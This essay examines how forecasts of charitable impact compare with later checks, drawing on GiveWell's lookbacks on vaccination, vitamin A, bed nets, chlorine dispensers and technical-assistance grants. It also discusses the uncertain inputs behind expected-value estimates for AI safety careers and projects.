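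Heavy tails in the *errors* have the opposite effect, because an extreme estimate is then more likely to be a mistake. The deworming spreadsheet shows that errors of a factor of 96 happen, which a normal curve with a typical error of a factor of two or three would practically rule out. An optimist therefore has to show that the best charities are better than the rest by a larger factor than the worst errors, not just that some charities are vastly better than others.

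### Haber's lower bound and GiveWell's reply

Noah Haber's *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, which won joint first prize in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work, argues that funding any programme whose best guess exceeds a threshold favours programmes with rough estimates, since those are more likely to exceed it by luck. Haber proposed giving every important input a range, simulating each programme's cost-effectiveness, and deciding by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th, so that a programme would have to look good even if things turned out fairly badly.

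A commenter replied that the problem would be small if true cost-effectiveness had heavy tails, because the best programmes would be too far ahead for ordinary errors to matter. Haber answered that the demonstration used normal distributions only for convenience, and that the upper tail has little effect on a low percentile anyway.

GiveWell replied in December 2023 that it had already discounted its inputs. Besides its large cut to the effect of deworming, it keeps only 74% of vitamin A's measured effect on deaths. If such discounts reflect what GiveWell believes, choosing by the 20th percentile would correct for the same uncertainty twice and unfairly penalise programmes like deworming. GiveWell could instead remove the discounts and shrink each final estimate towards a prior, but it thought its staff could better judge whether an effect on income was plausible than whether a whole programme's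 cost-effectiveness was.

GiveWell was right that a fixed percentile is a poor substitute for shrinkage, even if nobody has discounted the inputs. It reduces very high estimates too little and modest ones too much. If an estimate has a typical error of a factor of 3.2, its 20th percentile is 38% of its central value, however plausible that value is. A charity that looks 100 times as good as a typical one would therefore count as 38 times as good, while shrinkage in the log-normal example above gives 10. One that looks twice as good would count as 0.76 times as good, while shrinkage gives 1.4.

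But GiveWell's defence works only if its discounts are right, and it admitted that it hadn't discounted some of its inputs. It had averaged each country's laboratory tests to estimate how much mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide weakens nets. These tests are so noisy that results within one country can range from 0% to 100% of mosquitoes killed. Using these averages, GiveWell cut its estimate of nets' effect by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It thought most of this difference was noise and might be steering money away from Chad.

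Another input was the share of diarrhoea deaths caused by rotavirus, which a vaccine could prevent. GiveWell's figures implied 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria, but only 2% in Bihar, India, even though the vaccine had cut severe stomach illness by 54% in an Indian trial. GiveWell warned that dividing data by age, region and disease makes it easier to select options because of random errors in their estimates.

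titotal doubted the defence for another reason: GiveWell adjusts each programme separately and makes no allowance for then choosing among them. In theory it doesn't need to, because properly shrunk estimates remain accurate on average after selection. In practice the discounts are guesses, and programmes with too small a discount, such as No Lean Season, are more likely to reach the top. The optimizer's curse can therefore return through errors in the discounts meant to prevent it.

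GiveWell has not adopted Haber's rule. Answering *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty...*, a question posted after mid-2024, Alex Cohen said GiveWell still preferred to adjust its inputs. It had not yet added the ranges it had promised for its final estimates, but it intended to.

### What a run of downward revisions implies

A well-calibrated evaluator cannot expect her estimate to fall, on average, as she learns more. If her estimate is 10 but she expects further research to bring it to 8 on average, her expected value is already 8, and she should report 8 now. In symbols, if *E*₁ is the expected value given what she knows today and *E*₂ is the expected value given what she will know later, then her expectation today of *E*₂ must equal *E*₁.

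Unbiased estimates can fail this test. In a passage quoted in the comments on Muehlhauser's article, Smith and Winkler explain that an estimate may be unbiased *given the true value*, but a decision-maker needs one that is unbiased *given the estimate*. In the example of ten charities, the evaluator's figure for any particular charity is as likely to be too high as too low. But once she knows a charity came out on top, she can predict that its figure will fall.

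Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that the more GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. Sinick went further in 2013 and said that we should expect estimates of lives saved to keep falling. If either was confident that estimates would keep falling, the consistent response was to lower the current figure until he expected future revisions to average zero.

The rule applies to the average revision, so most revisions can still be downward. An estimate with a 90% chance of falling by 10% and a 10% chance of rising by 90% is calibrated. The average revision also depends on whether one counts lives per dollar or dollars per life. Suppose a charity saves an expected 0.5 lives per $1,000, and new research will show that the true figure is either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal probability. The estimate is calibrated, but the estimated cost per life will go from $2,000 to either $4,000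 or $1,333, an average of $2,667. The estimated cost of saving a life can therefore rise somewhat on average even when the estimates are good.

A few downward revisions in a row are also weak evidence. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely and independent, three in a row would all be downward one time in eight. The rule applies only to revisions caused by new information about the same thing, so a revision doesn't count if it was made because nets became more expensive or the program moved to another country.

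A trend that persists despite all this needs an explanation, and three likely ones predict different patterns.

| Cause | Which estimates fall | When they stop falling | How results compare with the latest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing shrinkage | Those at the top; those at the bottom tend to rise | Once new, independent data replace the original estimate | About equal |
| Optimism | Nearly all, including those of rejected options | Once someone removes the shared bias | Lower, until then |
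| One-sided search | Those that critics examine | When critics stop or start looking for good news too | Equal or higher |

The record in global health has signs of all three. Among DCP2's estimates, the impressive one for deworming got much worse on inspection, while the poor one for schistosomiasis got better. Missing shrinkage would produce this pattern, though two cases can't establish that it did. The Against Malaria Foundation's claim of $100 per life looks more like optimism. Sinick also had not searched hard for good news.

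More scrutiny of the models cannot easily separate these causes, because a critic who looks only for faults will find some in a good estimate as well as a bad one. Measured results can help, because if GiveWell's discounts have gone too far, its programmes should on average do better than it forecast.

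## What happened when forecasts of impact were checked afterwards

For most of its history, GiveWell revised its estimates by rechecking the evidence and the arithmetic. In July 2025 it began publishing lookbacks, which compare a past grant's forecast impact with a later estimate. Staff usually wait two to three years, find out what the charity spent and whom it reached, and rerun the cost-effectiveness model with the newer data. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's co-founder and chief executive, told donors in June 2026 that such checks are extremely rare among funders.

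The results have varied widely. These are the lookbacks on grants that paid for the direct delivery of a programme:

| Grant | Forecast | Later estimate | Later ÷ forecast | Main cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, vaccination in Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | 1.8 | Cost per child halved |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | 0.2 | Deficiency was rarer, and more children got supplements anyway |
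| Fortify Health, iron in flour | – | – | About 2 | More people reached for less money |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo | Child deaths about 25% lower | About 25% lower | About 1 | – |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers | 5 million users | About 2 million | About a third | Far fewer people used the dispensers |

### Two grants in Nigeria

New Incentives received its first $17 million from GiveWell for work between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell expected each enrolled child to cost about $40, but the actual cost was about $20, and the estimated cost-effectiveness rose from 11x to 25x. GiveWell attributed the lower cost to economies of scale, the charity's own savings and the falling value of Nigeria's currency, but had not worked out how much each contributed. Their relative sizes matter for the next forecast because the charity can maintain its own savings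 but can't count on another devaluation.

Alex Cohen, who leads the lookbacks, recalled that the grant was close to GiveWell's funding threshold when staff were deciding whether to make it. If they had guessed that costs would be slightly higher, they might have rejected a programme that they now rate at more than twice the threshold.

Helen Keller Intl helps governments run campaigns that give young children vitamin A supplements. GiveWell granted it $7.5 million to expand into five more Nigerian states, and the lookback covers the $5.5 million spent in the first two years. GiveWell had forecast that this spending would avert 2,200 deaths, at $2,500 each, but later estimated 450, at about $12,000 each. The estimate fell because new data showed that fewer Nigerian children lacked vitamin A, and more got supplements without the campaigns, than GiveWell had assumed. GiveWell is still highly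 uncertain how common the deficiency is, so the estimate could change again.

GiveWell's attempts to correct the forecast may also have done harm. In 2022, when it first estimated cost-effectiveness state by state, two of the new states fell below its threshold, and Helen Keller Intl left them shortly after starting work. GiveWell now thinks the abrupt exits may have strained relations with the state governments and contributed to a later decline in coverage. It has become more cautious about acting on data for single states because they are especially noisy.

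GiveWell changed its view in these two cases because of errors in its estimates of costs, the burden of disease and what would have happened anyway, not because of a new trial of vaccines or vitamin A. The burden of disease and what would have happened anyway were also among the largest sources of uncertainty in its model of bed nets in Uganda.

GiveWell estimates in its *May 2026 Updates* (2026) that a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which adds iron to flour, was roughly twice as cost-effective as forecast, because the charity reached more people than projected and spent much less than it had budgeted. The charity increased its production of fortified flour 30-fold after the grant, and GiveWell has renewed its support with $10 million over two years.

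### Counting deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo

None of these checks measured deaths. For New Incentives, GiveWell knows how many children enrolled and what that cost, but it infers the number of lives saved from an older trial and other research. GiveWell went further in its lookback on a 2023 grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), where it estimated the effect on child mortality directly.

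Net campaigns reach the country's provinces at different times. A child born just after a campaign is likely to sleep under a new net for its first year, while one born well before the campaign may at first have a worn net or none. GiveWell compared the survival of the two groups using a national household survey from 2023 and 2024, in which interviewers asked women about the births and deaths of their children.

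A comparison within one province could be misleading, because child deaths may have been falling anyway. In an invented example, 8% of children born before a campaign die young, compared with 6% of those born after it, which looks like a reduction of a quarter. But if deaths in provinces without a campaign fell from 8% to 7.6% over the same period, only 1.6 of the 2 percentage points can be due to the nets, a reduction of a fifth. This correction is possible because provinces had their campaigns at different times. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, the analysis also allows for a separate trend in each province.

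GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* reports that the risk of death fell by about a quarter. This was very close to GiveWell's assumption, so GiveWell concluded that the grant was about as cost-effective as forecast, or slightly more.

The check is valuable because it counts deaths from every cause, so it doesn't depend on an assumption in the Ugandan model that no net trial had tested. That assumption, about deaths recorded under other causes, accounted for three in every seven malaria deaths in the model. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) estimates that malaria contributes to 56% of deaths among the country's under-fives, and in GiveWell's model, nets cut malaria deaths by 24% to 56%, depending on the location. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 13% to 31% in all deaths, and the measured 25% falls inside that range. The match could still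 come from two errors that cancel out, such as overestimating malaria's share of deaths and underestimating the nets' effect.

The analysis covers only rural areas with above-average malaria, where nets should do the most good, so the effect across the whole country is probably smaller. It also tests net campaigns in the DRC generally, not the particular nets this grant paid for. GiveWell hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. As of August 2026, it was still reviewing the results and had not published the full lookback.

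GiveWell also sent interviewers to five provinces, chosen because campaigns there had run into trouble. They heard about fraud, distributors who favoured people they knew, and nets used to build log rafts. Hassenfeld thought the scale of these problems was consistent with the losses already in GiveWell's model. The survey data and the differences in timing had been available before, but GiveWell had lacked the staff to use them. Cohen said that AI tools had helped with the statistical analysis and the interview transcripts, and that their output was closely checked.

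The work led to the largest grant in GiveWell's history, $276 million for nets across the DRC from 2027 to 2029. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that more than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign, but only about 50% two years later and 20% after three. The grant therefore pays for campaigns every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five provinces. It will buy about 92 million nets, of which GiveWell thinks 46 million would not otherwise reach anyone. No study of births and deaths can check the 46 million figure, and any error in it would change the estimate of lives saved by the same proportion.

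### Chlorine dispensers: from 7x to a third of the users

Evidence Action, the charity behind No Lean Season, installs dispensers of liquid chlorine beside shared water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. People turn a valve to put a dose into their container before they fill it. In January 2022 GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million to maintain the existing dispensers and install about 24,000 more, and estimated the programme's cost-effectiveness at about 7x. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program* gives a range for each country, the lowest being 3.3x to 4.4x in Kenya and the highest 6.4x to 8.6x in Malawi. GiveWell funded the less cost-effective Kenyan programme partly because the Kenyan office supported the other two.

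Two years later the program seemed to be on track. Evidence Action was running about 53,000 dispensers, slightly more than planned, and had spent 92% of the projected budget. Its staff found chlorine in the water of 56% of the homes they tested, compared with GiveWell's forecast of 55%.

The first sign of a problem came from a separate study of water treatment and child survival in Kenya that GiveWell had partly funded. In March 2024 the researchers shared an analysis of villages where both they and Evidence Action had collected data. It suggested that only a third as many people were drinking chlorinated water as Evidence Action's figures implied. But the villages were imperfectly matched, the two groups used different methods, and the researchers had done much of their work at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

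Evidence Action then ran a better comparison in 69 Kenyan villages in late 2024. Its own staff repeated their routine monitoring, while independent interviewers tried to visit every household in the same villages. The independent survey implied about 40% fewer users than the routine monitoring.

When GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant appeared in September 2025, nobody had yet made the same comparison in Uganda or Malawi, so GiveWell assumed that the number of users there was 25% lower than previous estimates. Its original forecast had already taken off 10% for possible overestimation, so its estimate of users fell by only about 20%. Its estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness fell from 7x to 5x, and its estimate of deaths averted in 2022 and 2023 fell from 2,300 to 1,900. GiveWell put chlorination's effect on child mortality at 6%, and varying this from 3% to 10% moved the cost-effectiveness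 estimate only between 4x and 6x.

Independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi led to a much larger revision. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, about a third as many people were using the dispensers as previously estimated, or roughly 2 million instead of 5 million. If benefits fall in proportion to users, the original estimate of 7x becomes 2x to 3x, well below the range in the first lookback.

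GiveWell decided not to renew its funding in either country. It had made the same decision about Kenya in August 2024, mainly because its threshold had risen. By September 2025 the threshold was about 10x, so the programme would have fallen short even at the original estimate of 7x. GiveWell still thinks the 2022 grant was right given what it knew then, but it also thinks it should have paid for independent checks sooner. Its recent safe water grants all include outside surveys.

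Evidence Action tested its dispenser programmes against its own maximum of $690 per DALY averted. Its *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* puts the cost at $1,061 in Malawi and $618 in the better-performing part of Uganda. Evidence Action is closing the Malawian programme over 24 months and keeping 55% of the Ugandan one, so hundreds of thousands of people will lose dispensers they use.

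### How small departures multiplied

Evidence Action found that about 70% fewer people had chlorine in their water than its monitoring had indicated. It had overstated how many people had access to a dispenser, but the larger error was in the share of those people who used it, which was about a third of what had been recorded. These figures imply that the number of people with access was about 90% of the recorded number, since a third of 90% is 30%.

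The estimate of chlorine use was wrong for several reasons. Counting every household at more than 50,000 water points would have been too expensive, so Evidence Action took a sample of dispensers and relied on the local volunteers who maintained them to list the nearby households. Staff then chose households from these lists, but the selection favoured known users and missed people who had stopped adding chlorine or had never started. Staff measured chlorine by matching the colour of a water sample to a colour wheel, and the result depends partly on the tester's judgement and the light. The testers also worked alongside the people running the programme and wanted it to succeed.

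These departures can each be small and still produce a large discrepancy. Julie Faller, a programme director at GiveWell, described three or four biases that multiply into a substantial discrepancy, and other GiveWell staff count five or six contributing problems. Five errors that each inflate a figure by 25% would together multiply it by 3.05 (1.25^5), which is about the size of the discrepancy here. The actual errors compounded instead of partly cancelling out because they were mostly in the same direction.

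Evidence Action had supervisors telephone 5% to 10% of the households and staff look for suspicious locations, times and patterns of answers. These checks could show that an interview had taken place, but not that the interviewer had gone to a representative household or read the colour correctly.

Monitoring errors explain why nobody noticed the low use, but not why use was low. About 30% of the dispensers in the survey had no chlorine, which would reduce use by about 30% if people used all dispensers equally. The actual shortfall was far larger. Some families left their water untreated even when a working dispenser was full. Evidence Action thinks changing people's habits was a major difficulty, though it is still investigating the operational problems.

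The close match between 55% and 56% was not evidence of accuracy, because the forecast and the check came from the same monitoring system. The same weakness affected GiveWell's record of its own predictions. Seven of its 13 forecasts about the grant (54%) came true, compared with an average stated confidence of 65%. Six of the seven forecasts about monitoring data came true, so GiveWell looked slightly underconfident on those. But one of the six was a prediction that use in the new areas would be close to use in the old ones, and GiveWell had checked it against the inflated figures.

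### Helping governments instead of delivering

Technical assistance is harder to evaluate than dispensers, whose users can be counted. The charity helps a government run a health programme, and the government might have improved the programme without that help. Between 2019 and 2024 GiveWell recommended about $120 million in grants for technical assistance. In January 2026 it published lookbacks on its first five programmes, which had received about $45 million.

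GiveWell (2026) concludes that the grants broadly achieved their aims and that it would probably make them again, but with low confidence. Most of the later estimates have very wide ranges:

| Programme | Forecast | Later best guess | 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming in Indian schools | None made | 8x | 2x to 16x |
| Iron supplements for Indian children | 12x | 8x | 3x to 15x |
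| Pneumonia treatment in Tanzania | 5x | 9x | 2x to 13x |
| Syphilis testing in Liberia | 14x | 12x | 3x to 18x |
| Malaria vaccine in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi | 12x | 14x | 12x to 16x |

The range for the malaria vaccine is narrow because GiveWell is fairly confident that the assistance brought the rollout forward by a year. For the other programmes, the later estimates are too uncertain to show whether the forecasts were accurate. For example, the 12x forecast for iron supplements falls within the later range, but a forecast of 4x would have too.

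The iron grant shows why. Evidence Action helped five Indian states supply iron and folic acid tablets, mainly through schools, and hired outside firms to survey the results. The surveys show the share of children getting the full dose rising from 28% to 61% in two years, or 34 percentage points before rounding. The government's figures show a rise from 57% to 74%, or 17 points. The sources differ more on starting coverage than on the size of the increase.

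Neither rise measures what the grant achieved. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on this programme also reports that coverage rose from 43% to 62% in states that had received no assistance, according to government figures. Taken literally, coverage grew two points less in the states with help. GiveWell gives this comparison little weight because people familiar with the data consider them poor, and figures for past years had changed between downloads. Evidence Action had also chosen states with a lot of anaemia rather than choosing at random.

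Two groups of GiveWell staff arrived at very different figures for the same grant: 8x in the lookback and 19x in the analysis by the team considering its renewal. They made different assumptions about how fast anaemia was declining, how much iron reduces it, and what coverage would have been without help. The two figures differ from each other by more than either differs from the original forecast. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large grantmaker, has since paid to extend the programme to two more states, where GiveWell forecasts that coverage will rise by about 7 percentage points.

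Results for Development helped Tanzania's health ministry keep clinics supplied with a form of amoxicillin used to treat children's pneumonia. The share of facilities with the drug in stock rose from about 48% to 90%. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, GiveWell paid to track other medicines, including a pack of zinc and rehydration salts that had lost the same outside funding. Amoxicillin did better than these. But the government could replace the packs with separate sachets, so it had less reason to keep them in stock, and the comparison may overstate the grant's effect. Adam Salisbury, who led the work, found more persuasive evidence by interviewing officials. They told him that the ministry's model for predicting demand had been leading it to order too little, and that Results for Development had rebuilt the model.

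Scarce data made the Liberian grant hard to evaluate. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reports that about 90% of pregnant women who tested positive for syphilis got the right treatment in 2024, well above the 52% GiveWell had expected. But surveyors had found only 14 patient records to check in 2022 and 40 in 2023, so nobody knows how much the treatment rate had risen. GiveWell's estimate also assumes that Liberia would have introduced the tests four years later without help. An official agreed that it would have taken longer, but assuming a two-year delay would have been just as hard to refute.

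GiveWell decided to put less weight on detailed models for such grants and more on whether a charity has worked well with the government before. A detailed model describes a few routes to success, and these programmes kept taking others. The Tanzanian officials, for example, said they had also received help in forecasting demand for bed nets and HIV drugs, which no one had planned. GiveWell still wants models, but simpler ones that predict something it will later measure, since neither of its Indian grants had included a forecast of coverage. For AI safety work, it is also difficult to estimate what other people would have done.

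### Cash transfers and the upward revisions

GiveWell's largest recent upward revision, the tripling or quadrupling of its estimate for GiveDirectly's cash transfers, came from its first review of the research since 2019, not from a lookback. GiveWell shows how the changes added up in each country, with the previous estimate set at 1:

| After adding | Kenya | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Gains to neighbours | 1.8 | 2.0 |
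| Fewer child deaths | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Recipients' income before the transfer | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Longer-lasting gains | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Other benefits and drawbacks | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The third row reflects changes to two of GiveWell's assumptions. GiveWell had assumed that recipients everywhere were as well off as Kenyans, who lived on about $652 a year. In Malawi the figure was about $470, and an extra dollar does more good for a poorer person. GiveWell had also assumed that most of the gain disappeared after the first year, but newer studies suggested that it fades gradually.

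These changes run counter to Jonah Sinick's 2013 argument that closer study mostly uncovers problems. The old estimate had left out benefits, and adding them nearly doubled it before GiveWell changed anything else. But the revision is uncertain. Some of the outside experts GiveWell consulted thought it too generous and others too cautious. One reader also pointed out that GiveWell had not looked for similar gains to neighbours in its health programmes. GiveWell expected those gains to be smaller, because cash reaches whole villages at about the same time, but it had not yet investigated.

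### What nine comparisons can establish

Nine of the grants have both a forecast and a later estimate: the five direct delivery grants and all the technical assistance programmes except deworming. Dividing the later estimate by the forecast gives a median of 1, with four results above it and four below. The largest errors are by a factor of about two to five, in both directions. These estimates show no sign of the uniform fall that the earlier history of charity estimates might suggest.

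Nine results are too few to show whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average. The geometric mean of the ratio of actual to forecast impact is 0.9, but individual ratios typically differ from that by a factor of about 2.2. A standard 95% confidence interval for the mean therefore runs from about 0.5 to 1.6, so the forecasts could have been twice too high on average, or actual impact could have averaged 1.6 times the forecast. The interval assumes that the nine results are a random sample.

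Counting each grant equally also ignores differences in their size. GiveWell originally expected the dispensers to avert about 9,000 deaths over the whole grant. If they avert only a third of that, the dispensers, New Incentives and Helen Keller Intl will together avert about 11,400 deaths, roughly a quarter fewer than the 15,500 forecast. The success of the New Incentives vaccination grant makes up for much of the loss on the other two.

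The size of the errors fits GiveWell's statements of uncertainty fairly well. In its model for nets in Uganda, the middle half of possible results ran from 0.4 to 1.5 times the best guess. Four of the nine results fall within that range, about as many as one would expect if GiveWell's ranges were sound. This is only a rough test, because each programme should have its own range.

GiveWell did not choose the grants at random. It picked the first two because they were important, enough time had passed, and the results could inform upcoming decisions. The five technical assistance programmes were its earliest. The dispenser error might have gone unnoticed if another study had not happened to overlap with the programme, and most programmes have no such study nearby. Evidence Action believes its other large programmes are less vulnerable to the same problem because they use outside data collectors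 and several independent sources, but it is having experts check this.

The comparisons probably also understate how wrong the forecasts were, because the later estimates reuse many of the original inputs. If chlorination prevents half as many deaths as the trials suggest, the forecast and the later estimate are both double what they should be, and the ratio between them does not change. For the technical assistance grants, GiveWell updated only costs and coverage. It had not looked closely at whether another funder would have paid for the dispensers, which its forecast also depended on. Only the Congolese lookback estimated deaths from data on births and deaths, and GiveWell is now looking for ways to do the same for vaccination in northern Nigeria.

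## How AI safety impact is estimated and what checks the estimates have had

Estimates of the impact of AI safety work multiply a chain of inputs, as GiveWell's estimates for bed nets do. GiveWell could correct its forecast for chlorine dispensers because interviewers visited homes and tested the water. But no survey can detect the main effect of a safety researcher's work, which is a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe that may never happen.

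### One new researcher

In April 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania posted *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. The post compares a career in safety research with starting companies and giving the profits away. It estimates that someone who chose business would have to give GiveWell's top charities $5.1 million a year to do as much good as a safety researcher. Hazem used the AI model Claude for much of the sourcing and calculation, and tried to keep every input conservative so that the estimate would be a lower bound.

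| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Forecast |
| Fall in that risk per doubling of research | 5% | Guess |
| Working years before AGI | 3.6 | Forecast |
| Output in those years | 1.7 average researcher-years | Measured, but among Norwegian academics |
| Total output of the field | 15,000 researcher-years | Partly measured, from a count of about 1,100 staff |
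| Chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job | 30% | Guess |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Births measured, the rest guessed |
| Cost of saving a life through donations | $4,000 | GiveWell's estimates |
| Share of its value that a donation keeps | 74% | Forecast and guess |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Hazem assumed that a safety career stops mattering once AGI arrives, around 2033, because by then things have gone either well or very badly. The output figure comes from a 1989 study in which the less productive half of Norwegian academics averaged 0.3 times a typical colleague's output. Two years at 0.3 and 1.6 years at 0.7 add up to about 1.7.

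Hazem calculated the number of people at stake by assuming 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that humanity dies out for some other reason. This gives 3.3 billion ÷ 0.02 = 165 billion future people. Hazem halved that to account for the chance that civilisation would recover from the catastrophe, then added the 8 billion people now alive, for a total of about 90 billion. Counting only people now alive would cut the estimate to roughly $450,000 a year.

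Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000), or 0.00016, of a doubling. At 5% per doubling, that cuts a 0.75% risk by about eight millionths of its size, or six chances in 100 million. Only 30% of this reduction counts, because someone else might have done the work. Multiplying that 30% by 90 billion people gives about 1,650 lives, worth $6.6 million at $4,000 each.

Hazem's calculator gives $13.6 million, about twice the $6.6 million figure, so it must contain either a further step or an error. The last input, 74%, raises the result further because AGI could reduce the benefit of saving a child from malaria. If AGI soon ends poverty, the child might have survived without the donation, and if AGI kills everyone, the child gains only a couple of years. Dividing $13.6 million by 74% gives $18.4 million, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years. Starting from $6.6 million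 would give $2.5 million per year.

The 5% figure is the least well-supported part of the estimate. Hazem says that nobody has measured it, and took both the doubling rule and a range of 5% to 10% from comments on the EA Forum. The form of the rule is also open to dispute. Seven doublings, or 128 times as much research, would lower the risk by only 30% (1 − 0.95^7). A commenter on Jordan Taylor's 2022 estimate, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, pointed out that some people expect far more from a hundredfold increase in talent, even if they think no single researcher could solve the problem. A rule that assumes the same percentage reduction in risk from every doubling cannot represent that view.

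### What readers found

Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. On 18 May, nearly six weeks after publication, a member of the group commented that its 2022 estimate was 25%, and that even its least worried member had given more than 0.75%. Hazem had also dated Samotsvety's AGI forecast to January 2026, but the group had published it in January 2023. The member found several other articles online with the same wrong date. Hazem could not work out where the 0.75% had come from, but suspected a failure to double-check a number while using Claude to find sources.

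Replacing 0.75% with 25% and changing nothing else raises the estimate 33-fold, to about $170 million a year. Hazem left the article's text unchanged but added a notice that other numbers were probably wrong too and that the article now served only to show what follows from sceptical assumptions.

The correction fixed a citation but did not establish the size of the risk. The article also cites a tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists put it at 3%. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5%. These questions were not identical to Samotsvety's, but the answers span a factor of 66, and 0.75% lies within the range. The Samotsvety member agreed that the original inputs still made a conservative estimate. GiveWell could compare its corrected deworming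 spreadsheet with official figures for the burden of disease, but no such figures exist for AI catastrophe.

The same member thought the rest of the calculation looked about right and had independently reached a similar result. But agreement to within an order of magnitude would not expose the factor of two in the total, or another inconsistency. Hazem wrote that lowering the risk reduction per doubling from 5% to 3% cuts the result to $1 million a year. In a simple product, it should fall by 40%, to about $3 million. Nobody in the comments raised either point, though both can be checked with simple arithmetic.

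The timeline can change the result even more than the 33-fold increase that could come from replacing another input. The Samotsvety member called the group's 2023 forecast quite outdated and recommended those of the AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027. Hazem's imagined researcher graduates in May 2029. If such AI arrives in 2027 and ends the researcher's useful career, no working years are left, and the estimate falls to zero whatever the other inputs are.

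### The chance of doing harm

Michael Dickens, who has built several models of this kind, praised the analysis but thought its biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm. He thought much past safety work had sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. Work on today's models might also draw people away from problems that matter more for later models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that the whole difficulty is making one's impact positive, because even useless research takes up attention.

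Hazem suggested adding a 10% chance that research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. If the gain is 10% per doubling, the expected gain becomes 0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%, which is only a fifth lower. If harm and benefit were equally likely, the expected gain would be zero, and if harm were more likely, it would be negative. This probability is therefore the only input where an error can reverse a recommendation. Dickens doubted that adjusting the number would help much. He preferred that people entering the field first work out how earlier safety research had done damage and how they would avoid repeating it.

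Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had allowed for harm in a 2023 model that compares global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. Users give each input a range, and the model draws from those ranges 150,000 times in a Monte Carlo simulation, the method GiveWell used for bed nets. Mo Putera, another of Hazem's commenters, listed the default settings for a small AI safety project. Under these settings, the project has a 96.4% chance of making no difference. If it does make a difference, the effect is good 70% of the time, so the overall chance is 2.5% for success and 1.1% for harm. The default harm is also smaller than the default gain, so including it lowers the average benefit by only about an eighth.

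The average is still hard to estimate. When Rethink Priorities let the model run far into the future, its estimate for projects of this type switched between positive and negative from run to run, and stabilized only after billions of draws. Suppose a project decides humanity's fate in one possible future out of a million. A run of 150,000 draws then has an 86% chance of missing every such future, and a run that includes one gets an enormous gain or loss. More computing power solves that problem, but it cannot correct a wrong input. The team also warned that it drew every input independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would otherwise spread quickly through space, their expected value could be hugely negative.

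Readers disagreed about the default settings by far larger factors than any seen in global health, where the deworming error was a factor of 96. One reader feared that Rethink Priorities would undervalue work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10^20 because it had left out most of what an advanced civilisation could create, and proposed treating survival as worth 10^70 happy lives. Another replied that, if the population stayed at today's size, a future that large would require the risk of extinction to fall to around 10^−60 per century. The first reader answered that even a modest chance of near-perfect safety would be enough.

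The team replied that users should take all the defaults lightly and replace them with their own. But when a reader asked why the model gave a huge AI safety project a worse chance of having any effect than a small one, the team agreed that this looked wrong and said it would probably change it.

### Counting viewers

Other estimators stop earlier in the chain, at something they can count. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) ranked channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. The score multiplies views by video length, the share of each video watched, and three judgements: how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how far the evaluator agrees with that message. Good channels scored 150 to 300. By comparison, paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and YouTube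 advertising about 8.

Data from creators made the figures more accurate before publication. Abramovitch and Austin had assumed that viewers of the channel AI Species watched about half of each video, but its creator's records showed roughly a third. They had estimated the costs of another channel, Rational Animations, at about $3.5 million, but the channel reported $4.4 million. Larger corrections came within days of publication.

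| Channel | Published | Proposed correction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok | 18 adjusted minutes per dollar | 389 | 22 times higher |
| Robert Miles | 32 million minutes for $1 million | 121 to 144 million minutes for about $300,000 | 12.5 to 14.8 times higher |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 17 million views | About 1 million | 17 times fewer views |

Each of these corrections depends partly on which costs and views are counted. Trazzi counted the $8,000 in grant money he used, while Abramovitch counted 13 weeks of work at Trazzi's own rate, or $26,000, so that creators could not look efficient by working unpaid. Combining Trazzi's viewing data with Abramovitch's cost gives a score of about 120, nearly seven times the published one. Miles's larger total includes videos for another channel, Computerphile, but not what that channel spent. The million dollars that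 Abramovitch and Austin assigned to Miles was meant to cover a decade of his time. For the podcast, they compared the views of the institute's whole channel, including popular films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, with a cost that Trazzi took to be the podcast's alone.

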